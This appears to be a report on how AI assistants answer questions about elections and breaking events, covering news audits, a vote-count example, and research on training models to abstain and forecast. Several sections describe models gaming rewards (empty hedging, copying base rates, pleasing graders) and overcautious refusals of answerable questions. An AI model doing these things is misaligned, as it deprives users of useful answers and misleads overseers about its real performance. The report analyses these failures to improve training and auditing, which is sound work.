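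For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. 48% of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so only about 41% of all guides gave the right district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually left the district out. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

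This is the trade-off between coverage and error, and abstaining is hard to defend here because an address's district is a settled fact that anyone can look up. Leaving it out protects the chatbot's accuracy but makes the guide much less useful. Some guides also used their most confident wording where they were wrong. Claude introduced a list for Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed as Senate candidates two people who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

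Error rates in the other studies range from 0% to 29%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. The highest figure comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studied 2,400 prompts and responses from six models. Greenwood reports that 29% of the answers to ordinary English questions were flawed, but more than half of those were incomplete or unclear. Only about 12% of all answers were outdated or wrong. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a Princeton audit in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. States United found no factual errors in its second round, in early 2026, but ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time.

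NPR also reported on another study, by the organisation Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results from 151,872 answers by seven AI products about 63 close races. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. A third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or inaccurate, as were a tenth of ChatGPT's. Some of the study's other questions were about projected winners, but the interim results don't cover how the assistants answered them.

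Together with Anthropic's test, these results show that a search doesn't guarantee an accurate and complete answer. Sonnet 4.6 ran a search on 95% of Anthropic's prompts, but only 64% of its answers in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study were accurate and complete. The two tests used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the Post's reporters found one way a search can go wrong. ChatGPT relied on a largely AI-generated website, whose owner described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop," and as a result put a Georgia county in the wrong district.

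Answers in Spanish were worse than those in English. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 55% of the Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete. In Innovating for the Public Good's study, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The assistants did better with loaded questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. They rejected the premise in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. That is far better than their record on false premises in same-day news, probably because claims about illegal voting are old and fact-checkers have covered them often. A new claim about one county's ballots, made during a recount, would be a harder test.

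For its *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, Voting Monitor told ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day which issue a voter cared about and asked which candidate's record fitted best. It had collected 274,931 responses by November 1. Given the same question, at least one chatbot named a different candidate from the others 42% of the time. The site compares these picks with polls and betting markets. In Ohio's Senate race, for example, Sherrod Brown led by 4.6 points in the polls and by 23 points in the chatbots' picks.

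That comparison is easy to misread as a forecast. A chatbot that matches Brown to a voter worried about one issue has not predicted who will win, and the size of Brown's lead depends on which issues the site includes. For Alaska's governor, the site reported that chatbots picked Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins 49% of the time, that polls gave him 48% of the vote, and that markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning. The chatbot figure measures how well his positions match voters' priorities, the poll figure measures how many people support him, and the market figure measures how likely he is to win, yet the site described all three as giving the same picture of the race. An assistant that finds such figures in a search should say which of the three it is quoting.

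No published test seems to cover what assistants told people on election night. The closest is from 2024, when MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day until the November vote and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Daily testing can't show how answers change between the 9 p.m. and midnight vote totals. Innovating for the Public Good includes plans for questions about winners and legal disputes after the 2026 vote, but the final report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. It is therefore unknown whether assistants with AP's live counts ever named a winner too soon.

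### A three-point lead with 70% counted

Suppose a state expects a million ballots in a race between two candidates, Ruiz and Hale. At 10:40 p.m. officials have counted 700,000, and Ruiz leads by 3 percentage points, or 21,000 votes. The other 300,000 ballots come from counties where Hale is strong. A user asks, "Has Ruiz won?"

To catch up, Hale has to win the remaining ballots by 21,000 votes, which is 7% of 300,000. In general:

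margin needed in the remaining ballots = current lead × share counted ÷ share remaining

Here that is 3 × 70 ÷ 30, or 7 points. Hale would need about 53.5% of the remaining votes.

| Hale's margin in the remaining ballots | Votes he gains | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 12,000 | Ruiz wins by 9,000 |
| 7 points | 21,000 | Tie |
| 8 points | 24,000 | Hale wins by 3,000 |
| 12 points | 36,000 | Hale wins by 15,000 |

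Hale is ahead by 12 points among the ballots already counted in those counties. If the rest are similar, he wins, so he is the favourite even though he is behind overall. But the remaining ballots may differ, especially if the early ones were cast in person and the later ones by post. Suppose that in past elections, late ballots in such counties differed from early ones with a standard deviation of 5 points. Hale's expected margin is then one standard deviation above the 7 points he needs, which gives him about an 84% chance of winning.

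The estimate of how many ballots remain matters just as much. If there are only 200,000, Hale has to win them by 10.5 points, and his chance falls to about 62%. The assistant can use these two results as the ends of a range:

> "No, nobody has won yet. As of 10:40 p.m., Ruiz leads by 3 points with about 70% of the votes counted, and AP says it's too early to call. Hale needs to win the remaining ballots by about 7 points, and most of them come from counties he's winning by 12 so far. I'd put his chance of finishing ahead at roughly 60–85%, depending mainly on how many ballots are left. Officials expect to release the next large batch at midnight. If Hale wins it by much less than 7 points, Ruiz becomes the favourite."

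An assistant that nobody has tested on partial counts should leave out the range. Even a specialised model can go wrong on them, as FiveThirtyEight's did in 2018. The assistant should still keep the arithmetic, which needs no forecasting skill and corrects the impression that Ruiz is about to win. Users who know where the remaining ballots are will also be better prepared for a change of leader. Someone who has heard only that Ruiz is ahead may suspect fraud when Hale overtakes her at 1 a.m.

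By 2 a.m. officials have counted 970,000 ballots and Hale leads by 12,000. Ruiz would have to win the last 30,000 by 40 points, in counties that favour her opponent. That is mathematically possible but not realistic, and AP calls the race for Hale. The next morning the user writes, "Ruiz was ahead all evening and says she'll demand a recount. Who won?"

> "Hale won, according to AP, which called the race at 2:05 a.m. Ruiz led for most of the evening because the counties where Hale is strongest were the last to finish counting. Ruiz can ask for a recount, but Hale is about 12,000 votes ahead. Since 2000, only three of more than 30 statewide recounts have changed the winner, and all three races came down to hundreds of votes. The result becomes official when the state certifies it, which usually takes a few weeks."

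## Training the behaviour

Developers can ask for signpost answers in a system prompt, but models follow such instructions unevenly, so making the behaviour a default takes training. Researchers have trained models to abstain and, in separate work, to forecast, but none seem to have published an experiment that trains a model on the contradictory reports from an event's first hours. The forecasting experiments come closest because they use real events and hide the outcomes. The abstention experiments use trivia, maths problems and questions about dated facts, so they are only analogies for coups and ceasefires.

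### What models do without this training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on false premises, are subjective, leave out context or don't make clear what the user wants. Others are "stale", meaning the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.

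The models did best on questions with no known answer, abstaining almost perfectly on one such dataset, but struggled with the rest. On one set of stale questions, models that were more accurate elsewhere in the set tended to abstain less. Increasing the size of the same model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made it hardly any better at abstaining.

These results apply only indirectly to unfolding events. An assistant with web search should look up a stale fact instead of abstaining. Nobody knows the answer to "Who will win the war?", but a probability may still be useful. The benchmark also counts any expression of doubt as an abstention, so a bare refusal gets the same score as a signpost answer.

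The best-known finding is that reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem to a correct final answer, can reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. They also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made it worse. The models' reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both the reasoning models and the models they were built from.

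Work from 2026 finds the same problem in newer models but suggests it is less permanent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than 83 human participants. The models detected missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning and often answered anyway. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by halting a model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" accumulate.

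The effect of reasoning training also depends on the prompt. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model standard maths training. They measured its F1 score for abstention, which combines how often it abstains when it should with how often its abstentions are right. The score fell from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt mentioned abstaining, but rose from 54.2 to 60.8 when it didn't. When the researchers first trained the model to judge which of two chains of reasoning was more trustworthy, using about 70,000 comparisons, its abstention score was 5.6 points higher than after standard training, and its maths also improved.

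### Building snapshots from news archives

Snapshots of past events can serve for training as well as for testing. A developer could build them in five steps:

1. Choose events by how they began, for example every coup attempt in a dataset that also records failures.
2. Fix the question and its deadline, such as "Will the president still be in office in seven days?"
3. Save the reports available after two hours, twelve hours and three days, and hide everything later.
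4. Label what a careful reader could have known from each snapshot. Annotators who don't know how the event ended are best, because hindsight makes early clues look obvious.
5. Record the outcome separately, and use it only to score forecasts.

For the coup attempt in Benin, the labels might look like this.

| Snapshot | Did soldiers announce a takeover? | Is Talon in power now? | Will he be in a week? |
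|---|---|---|---|
| December 7, 11 a.m. | Settled: yes | Disputed | Open |
| December 7, 9 p.m. | Settled: yes | Settled: yes | Open, but very likely |
| December 9, 9 p.m. | Settled: yes | Settled: yes | Open, but very likely |

Talon stayed in office, so the outcome is the same in every row. But a model trained to write "the coup has failed" at 11 a.m. would learn to state things nobody could yet know. The outcome should affect only the score for the model's probability.

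*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of information in a similar way. The model being trained sees news only up to a cutoff, while another model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later news and records what happened. The questions are about events days or weeks ahead, not hours.

Software can write such questions in bulk. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183 questions after filtering. Coups are too rare to supply that many questions. Three snapshots of one coup also give much less evidence about forecasting than three coups, because they share a single outcome. All snapshots of an event should go into either the training set or the test set, since training a model on Benin at noon would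 give it the answer to Benin at 9 p.m.

### Keeping later information out

Date filters on search engines don't reliably exclude later information. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues took 393 forecasting questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One article from 2016 about North Korea had a sidebar reporting a missile launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran revealed the answer to a question because it ran to 2025 and listed no war.

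Leaks like these make a model look far more skilled than it is. On 93 questions, a model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as guessing 50%, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly.

Saved copies of pages are safer, but each needs a reliable timestamp. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) dates articles by when a web crawler captured them, because the pages' own publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Chandak and colleagues were stricter and showed their model nothing published in the month before a question resolved. That works for slow events, but a coup that lasts a day has no coverage a month earlier. Training on unfolding events requires copies timed to the hour, including live blogs as they stood at the time.

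Developers can add other checks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a language model to check each search result for later facts and blocks sites that publish outcomes. These checks will miss some leaks. The model that El Lahib and colleagues used to grade leaks agreed exactly with human graders on only 76% of pages.

The model may also remember how an event ended, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *TEMPO* (2026) found that models given this instruction still cited share prices from after the permitted date. Training a model to forecast, like testing it, therefore requires events that began after its knowledge cutoff, which leaves only a handful of coups for a recent model. Developers can still use older coups to teach it to attribute claims and lay out an answer.

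More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained their own answers, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for answers in the questions. Training on 10,000 cleaned and filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaked answers.

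The choice of which questions to include can also leak answers. Suppose that in March a developer collects questions of the form "Will the president resign before June?" and keeps only those that have already resolved. All of them will have the answer yes, because a "no" can't be final until June. Developers can avoid this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

Training on live questions avoids most of these problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model that runs its own searches and receives its reward when the event resolves. The drawback is that training has to wait for the outcomes.

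### Teaching realistic odds

Most dramatic possibilities in the news never happen. *The Corroboration Illusion* used a sample of 500 questions from forecasting sites, of which only 15% resolved to "yes". A model could answer "15%" to all of them without reading any news and get a Brier score of 0.128 (lower is better), about half the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50%". If it also answered "15%" for coup attempts, half of which succeed, its score would be 0.37, much worse than if it always answered "50%".

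Developers should choose training events by how they began, so that the set includes crises that died down as well as those that escalated. They should also word some questions so that "yes" means change and others so that it means continuity. This stops the model from learning that "no" is usually right, though it will still learn, correctly, that some kinds of event rarely escalate.

Splitting the training data 50–50 between outcomes for every kind of event would make the model overpredict rare outcomes. For example, if 2% of border clashes become wars but half of those in the training data do, the model will predict far too many wars. The training data should match the real rate for each kind of event, and the developer should compare the model's forecasts with that rate separately for coups, clashes and ceasefires.

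### Training on example answers

The simplest method is to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. For unfolding events, these would be signpost answers written from snapshots. Examples can teach a model to open with the time of its last check, or to name the minister who made a claim. They are worse at teaching it when to abstain.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this method, R-Tuning, in *TruthRL*. They asked a model each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they changed the target answer to "I don't know". They then trained the model on the resulting data. With search results available, this reduced wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 33.1% on CRAG, a set of factual questions, while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. But the labels describe what the model knew before training, so they go out of date as it learns.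 "I don't know" would also often be the wrong target for an assistant that can search for the answer.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, studied questions such as who someone's spouse was in a given year, some of which have no answer. Training on examples alone made a 1.5-billion-parameter model overconfident. But training with rewards failed unless the model had first trained on worked reasoning examples. After both stages, the model's rate of exactly correct answers was higher than GPT-4o's by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones.

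### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Training with these scores reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When they scored abstentions the same as errors, the model got 60.3% right but almost never abstained.

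They also tried different rewards for abstaining. The second column below gives the confidence at which answering and abstaining pay the same.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which also gives abstaining 0. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would be the best of the three, though never answering would be even better.

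The mix of training questions can determine how often a model abstains. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a fully correct answer, 1 for correctly replying "No Answer" and 0 for mistakes, apart from small credits for format and partly correct answers. The model rarely abstained when 12.4% of the training questions had no answer, but it abstained on every question when 50% had none.

Both results can probably be explained by the average reward available to a model that can't tell which questions are unanswerable. In the original mix, always abstaining earns an average of 0.12, while getting 10% of the answerable questions right earns 0.18. In the 50% mix, always abstaining earns 0.5, and the model would have to get half of the answerable questions right to match it. A developer who changes the share of open questions in a snapshot dataset therefore also changes the incentive to abstain,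 even if the reward function stays the same.

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded a model for stopping once it detected that information was missing. A correct response earned up to 1 point, and the model lost up to half a point depending on how much it reasoned after that. They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with missing information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. With a simple length penalty, that accuracy fell by 9 points.

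The model could also have increased this reward by flagging the missing information later, but the researchers checked and found that it had shortened its reasoning instead. The method suits a maths problem with a number left out, where more thought can't help, but during a coup, missing information is often a reason to search again.

### A reward that teaches silence

Suppose a developer wants verdicts only above the 80% threshold from earlier, and gives +1 for a correct verdict, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong verdict. A model that is right 75% of the time averages

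0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25

for each verdict. Declining earns 0, so the model learns always to decline.

The assistant could do better by giving verdicts selectively. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on 60 of every 100 questions and 52.5% of the time on the other 40, for an average of 75%. If it gave verdicts only on the 60, it would earn +0.5 on each, or +0.3 per question overall. But it has to keep giving verdicts while it learns to tell the two groups apart, and the average reward pushes it to stop before it has learned to. Starting with a penalty of 1 for wrong verdicts and raising it gradually might help.

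A common training method can also cancel the penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each answer with other answers to the same question, and its standard version divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose a model predicts that the president will stay in two answers and declines to predict in two others. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 if he stays, and −4, −4, 0 and 0 if he falls. After the division, the predictions score +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A wrong prediction now loses only as much as a correct one gains, so the confidence threshold for predicting falls from 80% to 50%.

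*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overconfidence in a trained forecaster. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme, though some of the model's answers turned into gibberish.

### Rewards for calibrated probabilities

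The alternative to paying for silence is to pay for an accurate statement of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer along with its confidence, q. Their method, RLCR, gives this reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states its confidence as q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

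If the squared error were replaced with a logarithmic penalty, the model could score higher by giving an answer it knew to be false. An honest answer with 50% confidence would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR, which also rewards calibrated confidence, cut the gap to 3 points, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary training. Calibration learned on trivia questions may therefore carry over only partly to predictions about unfolding events such as coups.

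In two experiments, Turtel's team trained models on real forecasting questions. In the 2025 study, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, 10,000 of them from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest generated by software. Each question came with headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for market prices. During training, a reply without a usable number received the worst possible reward. This penalty is reasonable for a forecasting tool, but it teaches a model never to abstain.

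*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on only 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration gap fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. It also beat a model seven times its size that hadn't had this training. The logarithmic reward didn't cause the problem that Damani and colleagues describe, because each question named the event in advance, so the model couldn't choose an answer it was sure was false.

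These two studies are the best evidence that training on outcomes can improve an assistant's forecasts. But the models received selected news and precisely worded questions, and neither study reports results for the first hours of a crisis.

### Adding credit for forecasts and signposts

The reward that trained the model to decline changes if the model may also state a probability. Suppose a forecast of q earns 1 − 4(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always earns 0, the same as declining. The table gives the expected rewards when the model's estimate is correct.

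| Chance of the likelier outcome | Verdict | Decline | Honest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −1.00 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 90% | +0.50 | 0 | +0.64 |

At 75% confidence, the model now scores higher by answering "75%" than by declining. Giving a probability also scores higher than giving a verdict at every confidence level short of certainty, so the model would stop giving verdicts. A developer who wants a plain "yes" when the evidence is strong could halve the credit for forecasts, so that verdicts score best again above about 85%.

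When an outcome is close to even, the forecast earns almost no reward, but credit for signposts, or developments to watch for, can make a full answer better than a refusal. The most objective way to award this credit is to wait for the next snapshot of reports and check whether the signpost appeared. A separate forecaster makes two estimates, one from the original reports alone and one after also learning the result of that check. The signpost earns credit according to how much the second estimate lowers the Brier score, averaged over many events. A signpost that moves an even chance to 80% or 20% would lower the expected score from 0.25 to 0.16. A vague one, such as "watch whether tensions rise", would lower it very little.

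None of the experiments above trained a model to choose signposts, so this scheme is untested. It also gives a model several ways to earn credit without being useful:

- **Copying the base rate.** If 2% of border clashes become wars, always answering "2%" earns about 0.92. The developer should pay only for improvement on the base rate.
- **Choosing an easier question.** If the model may set its own deadline, it can forecast that the president will still be in office in ten minutes. The training data has to fix the deadline.
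- **Naming obvious signs.** "If the president resigns, he has lost power" is certain to be right and tells the user nothing. Credit should require a sign that could appear well before the outcome.
- **Pleasing the grader.** If a language model scores the signposts by how good they sound, the assistant will learn to write ones that sound good. *FutureWorld* makes the related point that rewards based on a grading guide are an indirect substitute for real outcomes.

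### Side effects

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions and then tested it on school maths problems, of which it had got 83.0% right before the training. The effect was most extreme with R-Tuning, after which the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. When trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 instead, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

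Caution can also spread to settled questions. After Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of dated facts, they tested it on SQuAD, a reading test that includes 1,531 unanswerable questions. The model correctly abstained on 1,062 of these, up from 193 before training, but it also wrongly declined 330 answerable questions, up from 19. A comparable error in an assistant would be saying "reports are still coming in" about a coup that ended last month.

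Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 1,266 of the unanswerable questions before it and only 11 afterwards, even though it had earned rewards for abstaining during training. A model that behaves well on coups may therefore still behave badly on bank failures, so a developer has to test each kind of event.

Empty hedging is harder to detect because it looks like modesty. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score on open-ended questions, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A correct guess at low confidence added so little reward that the model had little incentive to guess. Adding a reward for accuracy cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. An assistant might learn a more polished hedge, such as "the situation is fluid and much remains uncertain", which is true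 of nearly every crisis.

Training on pairs of snapshots offers some protection against all of these faults. If a user asks "Is Talon in power?" at 11 a.m. on December 7, the model should attribute the claims it reports and say that the answer is in doubt. By 9 p.m. on December 9, it should answer "yes". A model that hedges both times has learned to be cautious in general, while answering "yes" both times shows that it has learned to ignore the state of the evidence. Training on both snapshots rewards the model only for noticing the difference. The developer can keep other pairs for testing and reject any version of the model that declines the settled question, however well it handles the open one.

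## Auditing the behaviour on live events

A developer can test an assistant on saved snapshots before releasing it, but those tests don't show what users get on the day of a real coup, because the developer may have since changed the search tool, blocked a topic or sent news questions to a cheaper model. An outside group can check what users get by questioning the released product while the event unfolds. Several organisations already audit how assistants handle news, though none set out to score predictions.

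### What existing audits test

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is one of the largest news audits. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

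One of the hardest questions was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, although the story was no longer developing. The organisers had to choose their questions well in advance, so they included few stories that were still changing when the assistants answered. They also told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since assistants can draw readers away from their sites and misquote them.

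The ratings company NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots for false claims. For the August 2025 edition, it wrote three prompts about each of ten false claims: one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May.

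These rates don't estimate what ordinary users see, because two-thirds of the August prompts were leading or hostile. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested whether Russian propaganda was getting into chatbots' replies and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. It attributed the problem more to "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, than to deliberate manipulation. The first hours of a coup are also a data void, but NewsGuard's method can't test them well because it uses only claims already known to be false.

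NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They asked each chatbot two questions in English about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one leading ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports 12 outright failures in 180 answers, or 7%. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, fell somewhere in between.

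Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR would not count this answer as a debunk. The chatbots failed 7% of the time if an auditor accepts such late caveats, and about 25% if not. For unfolding events, auditors should judge the opening of the answer separately, because a frightened user may read nothing else.

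The charity Full Fact (2026) came closer to testing how answers change as evidence arrives. Over five months, it asked chatbots about doubtful claims before and after publishing its fact checks, and it recorded 39 major errors. Two versions of Gemini still described a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real after Full Fact had exposed it. But Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Companies objected that it had tested older models and had used the API, the connection for developers, instead of the public apps. The objection about the API is reasonable, because an app may have different instructions and search tools.

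In a newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. One of the five criteria is consistency, which includes giving materially the same answer over time. This suits a question about voter ID, but an assistant that describes a coup the same way at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. has probably missed new developments.

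The Stanford-led audit and the midterm studies used more recent news, but they too tested mainly settled facts.

### Why the refusal rate misleads

NewsGuard's two August audits show how much the results depend on how refusals are counted. NewsGuard sorts every answer into one of three groups, so the share of debunks is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
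|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots repeated nearly twice as many false claims, but they also debunked more. In selective prediction terms, their coverage rose from 69% to 100%, while the error rate among their answers rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard also uses a "fail rate", which its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) defines as false claims plus non-responses. That rate improved from 49% to 35%.

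We can use Chow's rule to decide which year was better once we set a penalty for not answering. If a false answer has a penalty of 1 and a non-response has a penalty of d, the total penalty per 100 questions is 18 + 31d for 2024 and 35 for 2025. These totals are equal when d is about 0.55, so the 2025 chatbots were better only if getting no answer is more than about 55% as bad as getting a false one. NewsGuard used different claims each year, so some of the change may come from the questions.

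The EBU and BBC excluded refusals from their ratings. They counted only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions and saw this as a sign of overconfidence. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had tried to fill a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know". NewsGuard would have counted a non-response as a failure, while AbstentionBench would have counted any expression of doubt as an abstention.

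Even with one agreed definition of refusal, a refusal rate doesn't show which questions an assistant refused. Suppose an audit has 50 questions about settled facts and 50 about open outcomes. One assistant declines 25 of the open questions, and another declines 25 of the settled ones. Both have a refusal rate of 25%, but the second is withholding facts that users need.

A company can also reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that Gemini often declined questions about the UK election of July 4, 2024, when tested in the two weeks before it. NPR found that Bing's AI summaries appeared for fewer than half of its queries and failed most of the time. After NPR sent the failed queries to Microsoft, those queries no longer produced a summary. NPR would find fewer failures if it repeated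 its test, even if Bing's summaries hadn't improved.

### What to measure

To judge whether a verdict came too early, auditors need a record of what a careful reader could have known at the time. In each round of questions, two journalists who haven't seen the assistants' answers should write an evidence sheet, listing which facts are settled, disputed or open and giving their own odds for anything that isn't settled.

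| Measure | Answers to include | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | Answers about settled events | The assistant denies that the event happened |
| Premature verdicts | Answers about disputed or open questions | The assistant states one outcome flatly, though the journalists put it below 80% |
| Needless refusals | All answers | The assistant withholds a settled fact, or declines an open question and offers nothing else |
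| Calibration | Answers that state a chance | Outcomes occur clearly more or less often than the assistant's odds imply |
| Value of signposts | Answers that name a signpost | The sign appears about as often under one outcome as under the other |
| Response to evidence | Answers from successive rounds | The answer stays the same after major news, or changes without any |
| Consistency | Answers to matched questions | The facts or odds depend on the language, the side the wording favours, or the phrasing |

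The audit should include a few rumours for which there is no evidence and count how often the assistant confirms them, because a test that counted only false denials would miss an assistant that agreed with everything. Assistants also sometimes deny events that happened. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film.

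A premature verdict counts as a failure even if it comes true. For example, "the coup has failed" would have been premature at 11 a.m. in Benin, even though the coup did fail. If auditors counted only wrong verdicts, an assistant that always predicted the government would survive would score well in any month when several coups failed.

Auditors should compare the Brier score of the assistant's odds with that of the base rate, as in a developer's own tests. They should count twenty forecasts about whether one president survives as a single case.

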